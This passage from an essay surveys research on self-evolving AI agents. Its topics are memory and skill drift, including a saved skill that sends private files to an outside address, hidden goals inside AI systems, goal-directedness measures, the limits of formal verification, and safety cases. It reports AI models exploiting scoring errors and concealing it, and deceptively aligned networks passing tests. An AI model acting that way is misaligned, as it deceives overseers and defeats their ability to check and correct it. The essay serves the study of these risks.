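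The results for tools are harder to interpret. Agents wrote a tool for one task and then had a chance to reuse it in a riskier one, and on average 65.5% of these cases ended unsafely. The main results include no comparison with agents that wrote a new tool each time, so they show that agents write and use tools carelessly, but not how much saving and reusing tools increased the rate of unsafe outcomes.

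Later work supports the findings on memory. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), attacks succeeded much less often after the researchers removed a contaminated memory, and models remained vulnerable when they used a more realistic memory system. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also uses Shao and colleagues' term "misevolution" and includes tests for it in memory and tools.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

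The 2013 critic worried most about procedures that an AI writes and later thinks with. Agents now save such procedures as skills, and *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a saved skill is harmful. In its example, a user asks an agent to set up an automatic step that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. Many tasks later, somebody asks for the standard setup in a new project. The agent follows the saved skill and sends out the files, although nobody asked it to do so for this project.

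Mao and colleagues wiped everything except the skill library between tasks, so any lasting change had to come from the library. Each agent did nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent program and method for writing skills. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session and 15 caused harm there. Agents without a growing library caused almost no harm.

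All 21 combinations used the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the study provides little evidence about how models differ. The harm came mainly from the malicious tasks. When the researchers replaced these with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. The library mostly preserved a user's bad intentions. Someone else's purposes can enter the writable part of an AI this way, but in the critic's scenario the AI's own code develops a different goal.

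### Whether drift amounts to a second goal

None of these studies found a nested optimiser. A saved skill repeats a procedure, and the customer-service agent picked up a bad rule of thumb. A nested optimiser would have its own goal and would find another way to reach it when the usual way was blocked. If the customer-service agent could no longer grant refunds and started giving away free upgrades to keep its ratings high, that would be better evidence of a second goal, but the refund experiment did not test this.

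Falling refusal rates are even weaker evidence. An agent that writes harmful code on request is doing what the user wants and has stopped applying a restriction its developers wanted. That may be dangerous, but it can happen without the agent acquiring a new goal.

However, a second goal would need little space in an agent of this kind. The house-building AI's stair designer had to contain its own search, but a line in a memory file doesn't, because the model that reads it can already plan. Suppose that, after a profitable month, the reservoir agent writes: "The operators are pleased when the turbines run at full power." A capable model could build months of plans around that sentence. The rival optimiser would then be the host's own planning ability, redirected by that line towards generating electricity.

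This makes the critic's conclusion easier to reach than he supposed, though it involves less of a separate mind. Whether it happens depends on how much weight the model gives such a line. More capable models could make better plans from it, but they may also be more likely to notice that it conflicts with their instructions. The stock-trading results give some support to the second possibility, since the newer models mostly kept to their goal until they inherited a long record of another agent's drift.

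A saved script that starts another copy of the model with its own instructions would be closer to a nested mind. An agent might write one for a good reason, such as dividing up a long job. The copy would receive only a short description of its part, so it could overlook the rest of the job, as the stair designer forgot the kitchen.

### What can be read can be reset

The more reassuring reading of this evidence is that most of what these agents learn is text. *Autoreflection* describes an OpenClaw agent's files as open to inspection in a way that a person's self-image is not. An engineer can search the reservoir agent's memory for "turbines", compare the file with last month's copy and delete the faulty line. If she can't find the fault, she can empty the file. In several of the experiments, the unsafe behaviour largely disappeared once the memory was removed. Zhang and colleagues likewise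 recorded every change to their agents' code so that they could go back to an earlier version.

Weights allow less of this. A developer can restore an earlier copy of a network, but she can't delete one bad lesson from it. When Shao and colleagues gave more safety training to a model that had become less safe by training itself, its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before it trained itself.

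Automatic checks on text can work well too. Mao and colleagues had a model review each new skill, removed unsafe passages in a separate step, and withdrew skills that later led to harm. In tests on OpenClaw, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version, which kept a repaired skill only if it still worked, had 5.3% harm and 52.0% completion.

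Reading the agent's memory and code helps only if the reader recognises the danger. The workflow that cut refusals to 5.6% looked innocuous. Zhang and colleagues also warn that repeated self-modification could produce code too complex for people to understand. Warning the agent is not enough either. When Shao and colleagues told the agent with the strategy notes to treat the notes only as references, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

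A reset also removes only what the agent has written. If training left the model with a goal its developers didn't intend, that goal survives every reset and can influence the next set of notes.

To exclude a second goal, someone would have to prove that $f_\theta(p, m, x)$ is an acceptable action for every memory $m$ the agent could accumulate and every situation $x$ it could meet. Freezing the weights makes this easier in one respect, because the proof would concern a single fixed function. But a memory of 1,000 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, has $10^{4000}$ possible contents. If the agent can also rewrite its main program, the proof has to cover every program it might write.

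## A proof about a trained network, and the guarantee that would be needed

The 2013 critic would have accepted a goal lock if its designer could prove that no program inside the AI would ever act as a second mind with its own goals. Suppose the engineers at the reservoir have trained a network and frozen its weights, and they want such a proof before connecting it to the dam. They would first have to write down what they want to prove.

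### The guarantee written out

Let $s_0$ be the system as the engineers install it. Let $R$ be the set of all states it could reach from there, through learning or self-modification, in any surroundings it might meet. If the host's goal is $g_H$, the critic's demand is that for every state $s$ in $R$ and every component $c$ of $s$,

$$(c \text{ optimises for } g)\ \wedge\ (c \text{ influences the host's actions})\ \Rightarrow\ g = g_H$$

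A component can be any combination of fragments, because the three harmless procedures at the dam formed an electricity maximiser only when they worked together.

Taken literally, this is too strict. The stair designer optimises for stairs, which are only part of the host's goal, and it influences the house. A chess program's search for its opponent's best replies also influences its own moves. The engineers want to exclude only components that make the host's actions worse by the standard of $g_H$, and they would have to decide how much worse is acceptable.

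Even this weaker statement makes four demands on anyone who wants to prove it:

1. They need a definition of "optimises for $g$" that is precise enough to use in a proof.
2. They need a model of the surroundings, because the effects of an action depend on them.
3. The proof has to remain valid after every further change to the system.
4. Somebody has to be able to afford to find the proof and check it.

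### Deciding whether something has a goal

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal search, which is hard to identify in a large network. Other researchers start from behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may credit a system with a goal when doing so helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure.

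They compare the real agent with a family of imaginary agents that all pursue a utility function $U$ but differ in competence. At $\beta = 0$ the imaginary agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it makes fewer mistakes. The score is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(d_t) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right)\right]$$

where $d_t$ is the real agent's decision at time $t$, $\pi_\beta(d_t)$ is the probability that the imaginary agent would make the same decision, and $n$ is the number of options. The score measures how much better the hypothesis "it is pursuing $U$" predicts the agent than a blind guess does.

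Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best imaginary agent does the same, and the average logarithm of its predictions is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. A blind guess gets $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores the same, because its behaviour is just as predictable.

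When an agent's goal is unknown, the researchers try many utility functions and take the highest score, which can produce a false alarm. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four and tested agents that were optimal for each version. The score for the real goal fell, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. The highest score over all goals stayed high, because the agents always went to the nearest target squares and so looked as if their goal was to reach only those.

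The measure also does not reliably distinguish subgoals from final goals. If the reservoir AI can affect the town only through the water level, it will score at least as high for controlling the level as for supplying the town. MacDermott and colleagues consider this an advantage because a goal about next week will already show up in what the agent does about tomorrow. But a proof that no component pursues another goal would have to distinguish a subgoal from a final goal.

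A low score is weak evidence that a goal is absent. If the engineers never think to measure electricity, an agent that pursues it may appear to have no goal. If they measure the agent's own actions, every agent that behaves consistently gets the maximum score, for the same reason that every policy is optimal for some utility function. The score also describes behaviour only in the situations they measured, and may be intractable to compute for large systems.

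Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score only measures how well a formal model fits the system. They ask whether a mouse that heads for cheese wants this piece or any piece, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Each extra condition defines a slightly different goal, and the same behaviour may fit them all.

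That is a serious problem for a guarantee that requires $g = g_H$ exactly, but a less serious one for a guarantee that allows a margin. The engineers don't need to know whether the network's goal is to supply households or to supply them by Tuesday, as long as neither goal would lead it to empty the reservoir.

Looking inside the network could help where behaviour is ambiguous. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square in a grid. It did equally well when they rotated or reflected the grid, which suggests that it was responding to the task. But when they added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one passed a key, the model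 collected the key 67.3% of the time.

Probes trained on the model's internal activity recovered a rough map showing the agent's position and the goal, and several planned moves. The model's actions mostly agreed with this map. The activity held more of the map and longer plans before the model reasoned about its move than afterwards, when it mainly indicated the next step.

So researchers can read some of what an agent is aiming at from its internal activity. But they had chosen the goal square themselves, so they knew what to look for and could train the probes on the right answers. This isn't possible for a goal that nobody suspects, because there are no right answers to train on. Arghal and colleagues also note that behavioural experiments alone could in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under assumptions that a language model is unlikely to meet, such as perfectly optimal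 behaviour.

### Judging outcomes by a model of the world

The engineers could stop trying to define goals and require only that the system's actions have acceptable results. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general framework for this with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

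At the reservoir, the world model would cover rainfall, leaks and demand. The specification might require that the chance of any household going without water in the next year stay below 1%. The verifier could then check each plan for the gates before anyone carries it out. If a plan passed, it would not matter whether the network that wrote it had electricity as its goal.

The framework removes the need to define a goal, but its proofs depend on the world model being accurate. The reservoir AI with a locked utility function went wrong because its model was false, and a false model would make a proof misleading too. In this framework, though, people can write or inspect the model, and the AI has no authority to change it.

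Critics doubt that anyone can write such models for the tasks that matter most. In a 2024 LessWrong essay, "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety", Andrew Dickson argued that a proof concerns symbols, and that applying it to the physical world requires detailed models and measurements that nobody has. For example, proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of how it would affect a human body.

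Supporters answer that a model can cover a range of possibilities where it can't be exact. If nobody knows how much rain will fall, the model can cover everything from drought to flood, and a plan that passes will be safe in all of these cases. This works for a dam, but fewer plans pass as the model covers more possibilities, and a model that covered every possible reaction by the townspeople might rule out every plan.

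Work on the approach has started with narrower problems. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to produce such models and proofs for particular industries. AI systems have also become better at finding proofs. In 2025 a system from the company Harmonic solved five of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and a computer checked each proof. Such systems could make verification take much less work, but an Olympiad problem comes with a precise statement of what to prove.

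A correct proof can describe an idealised version of a program rather than the one that runs. A computer can check the proof's steps, but a person still has to check that the theorem is about the real program. Neural networks, for instance, use arithmetic that rounds its results. In the usual 64-bit format, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ comes out as 0 instead of 1, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic needs a further argument about rounding.

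### What no algorithm can decide

Some researchers think that proving such a guarantee is impossible, whatever definition or world model the engineers choose. Their main evidence is a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It shows that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs do, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

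The proof is short. Suppose the engineers had a perfect checker for the property "never empties the reservoir".

1. Take any program $T$, and let $G$ be a program that empties the reservoir.
2. Write a new program $N$ that first runs $T$ and then, if $T$ ever finishes, runs $G$.
3. If $T$ finishes, $N$ empties the reservoir. If $T$ runs for ever, $N$ never gets as far as $G$ and does no harm.
4. So by checking $N$, the engineers would learn whether $T$ finishes.

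But Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. Steps like the four above work for any other property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this argument to AI. They described a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms humans. The program causes harm only if the computation halts, so anyone who could always predict harm could also solve Turing's halting problem. They concluded that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle.

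The conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. No method can decide every case, but someone may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe, as the seL4 team did with its kernel.

Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if a control strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Real boxes, such as a concrete bunker, don't meet the second condition because they block harmless actions along with harmful ones. The theorem therefore doesn't show that such a box must fail to prevent harm.

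Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those used in train scheduling, but argue that a superintelligence would need a Turing-complete language and the state of the world as its input, which rules out such restrictions. If they are right, engineers must choose between a fully general AI and one they can verify. Computability theory can't settle their claim about what general intelligence requires, which is much like the critic's claim in 2013 that an AI has to write its own procedures.

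Rice's theorem also applies only partly to the written-out guarantee. The theorem concerns what a program does, not how it is built, and "no component optimises for another goal" is partly a statement about construction. An algorithm can easily check some facts about construction, such as whether a program contains fewer than 100 instructions. If somebody found a structural sign of an inner search, a checker could look for it without contradicting the theorem. The check would be useful only if every harmful search showed the sign, and proving that would again require facts about behaviour.

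### Programs designed to be provable

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and argue from it that engineers should build an AI from a few components they have proved safe, combined only in ways that preserve safety, rather than build an arbitrary AI and then try to verify it. Infinitely many AIs can be built this way, each with a proof that it is safe.

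A trained network always finishes, because an input passes through a fixed number of layers before the network gives its output. If inputs are $L$ bits long, the engineers could in principle test all $2^L$ of them. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this finite check, but the check would take far too long for inputs of any realistic length.

Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. A judge function $J$ checks each output of the network, and the system replaces any output that $J$ rejects with a harmless one. Whatever the network contains, the system as a whole never produces an output that $J$ rejects. They admit that the main difficulty is defining $J$. A judge for the dam would have to distinguish safe releases of water from unsafe ones, so it would need a specification and a world model.

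The filter is a box, like the fixed code that checked each staircase, and it has the same weakness when the outputs become too complicated to judge one by one.

The guarantee can be lost when the network becomes part of an agent. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, points out that a program that repeatedly calls a language model may never stop, even though each call does. Their judge also examines single outputs, so it can miss harm that builds up over a hundred acceptable steps. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into one of a few final states (they have about 32 in mind) after a set number of steps. People could then study each state.

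### After the next change

A proof about a network's frozen weights no longer applies once somebody retrains the network. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that this defeats the approach of Melo and colleagues. In his view, an AI that always halts may be verifiable in its current form, but a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee that covers whatever it becomes next.

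His central theorem is that no algorithm can tell, for every self-modifying system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next change. For example, a safe program might run some computation $T$ and install an unsafe successor if $T$ ever finishes. Predicting whether the program will stay safe requires predicting whether $T$ finishes, which is Turing's halting problem. Using a second AI to check the first doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needed auditing.

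Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing in any way that matters can have lasting certified safety. That is too strong if it means every lasting guarantee requires the AI to stop learning. The theorem rules out a test that works for all self-modifying systems, but the engineers need a proof for only one. Suppose the filter $J$ sits in hardware that the AI can't alter. Then the system will never produce an output that $J$ rejects, even if the network behind it changes completely.

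He would probably answer that such a system is no longer free to modify itself in general, and he does describe shields and boxes as sacrificing that freedom. The disagreement is then mostly about what "general" means. Both positions imply that a lasting guarantee requires some part of the system to stay fixed. The Gödel machine was designed to have no fixed part, but Löb's theorem became an obstacle when it had to accept successors that also relied on proofs.

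Another option is to produce a new proof after each change, if proofs are cheap enough.

### What a proof about a small network costs

The clearest figures come from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small networks to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one layer and, by the dimensions they give, about 8,300 parameters. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

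Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks did it. A network gives each number in the list attention that roughly triples each time the number goes up by one, then copies the number with the most attention. Other parts of the network contribute almost nothing.

They then used this knowledge to write proofs. Each proof has a general part and a calculation. The general part shows that for any network $M$ of this design,

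$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy of } M$$

where $C$ is a procedure that takes the network's weights and returns a number. The calculation runs $C$ on one particular network. After retraining, the engineers would need to repeat only the calculation, so the general part would survive every change to the weights. It would not survive a change of design, and nothing ensures that the new number will be as good as the old one.

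The researchers tried 102 versions of $C$. Some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks, were:

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 16.8 million lists | $2^{47}$, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Test only lists with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Work out limits for parts of the network separately | $2^{21}$, about 2 million | 70.2% |
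| The same, with cruder limits | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the parts that contribute little or follow a simple pattern | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

The second strategy takes about four million times less computing than the first. It works because, mathematically, if one of these networks is correct on certain simpler lists, it must also be correct on the more varied lists built from the same numbers. The saving grows with the size of the task. For lists of ten numbers, the first strategy would need about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is close to outside estimates of the computing used to train GPT-4. The second would need about 200 million.

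The shorter proofs lose accuracy because they use worst-case values for whatever they skip. For example, a quick way to find a lower limit on the total of two quantities is to add the lowest value of each. If both depend on the same input, the two lowest values may need different inputs and never occur together, in which case the limit is too low. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving the shared part of one quantity into the other, which raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

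A better understanding of a network made a shorter proof possible. Among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful account of the network also gave better guarantees. These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to prove things about networks by studying how they work inside.

The main obstacle was noise, the many small irregularities in a trained network that have no known purpose. In practice they largely cancel out, but a proof has to cover the case where they all push in the same direction, unless someone can show why they don't. Ten thousand random errors of size 1 typically add up to about 100, but in the worst case they add up to 10,000. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the matrices that determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They expect this problem to get worse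 in networks with more layers. One remedy they suggest is to settle for arguments about the typical case, which would no longer be proofs.

The critic's guarantee faces a further difficulty because these theorems are about average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.31% leaves almost 790,000 lists on which the network might be wrong. A network with a hidden goal could behave perfectly on the other 16 million lists and pursue that goal on the 790,000. To rule that out, the proof would have to cover the worst input, and the task would need a clear definition of "wrong".

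### Larger networks

Other researchers verify much larger networks, but they prove less about them. In the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, programs try to prove that networks meet given requirements. Its 2022 and 2023 benchmarks included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many.

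Existing proofs fall short of the guarantee needed even more in scope than in network size. A typical proof about an image classifier shows only that small changes to one particular picture will not change its label. The engineers at the dam need a guarantee that covers every situation the network might have to operate in, including droughts that never appeared in its training.

The guarantee for Cohen and colleagues' imitator covers long runs of decisions, but it comes from how the imitator combines its hypotheses. Nobody has a comparable result for a single large network trained by gradient descent.

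### What developers offer instead of proof

A developer can write a safety case instead of a proof. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have required them for decades. OpenAI described safety cases for AI in September 2026.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make for an AI's safety into four kinds. She may argue that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it if it tried, or that it can be trusted not to try. For very advanced systems, she might also rely on the judgement of other AIs she already has reason to trust.

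The first two arguments hold regardless of the AI's goals. If the reservoir network can only recommend a release and a fixed program limits the flow, a hidden preference for generating electricity can do little damage. Both are arguments for boxing the AI, and they weaken as it becomes more capable or is given more to do. Only the argument from trust needs something like the critic's guarantee.

Evidence that a network can be trusted comes largely from tests, which a deceptively aligned network may pass. Suppose the engineers think there is a 1% chance that the network has a hidden goal. If a network with a hidden goal would pass the tests as reliably as an honest one, a pass leaves the chance at 1%, however many tests there are. If the tests would expose half of such networks, a pass lowers it to about 0.5%. So the engineers need some idea of how often their tests expose hidden goals, and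 they can't learn that from a network that passes.

Gumbau Mezquita proves a related result about checks with limited time, tests or observations. For any such check that doesn't reject sound evidence, there is a possible series of self-modifications that passes at every stage while the system stays unsafe. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a real system is to follow that path.

Researchers can measure how good the tests are by planting a hidden goal in a model and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then gave the model to four teams who did not know its objective. Three teams found the objective by studying the model's behaviour, internal activity and training data. The fourth team, which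 could only talk to the model, did not find it.

This is evidence that auditors can find a hidden goal without a proof, at least when they have full access to the model and its training data. But the researchers had planted the goal using training data that the successful teams could search, and the teams knew there was something to find. A goal that arose by accident might not be traceable in the training data, and a more capable model might hide its goal better.
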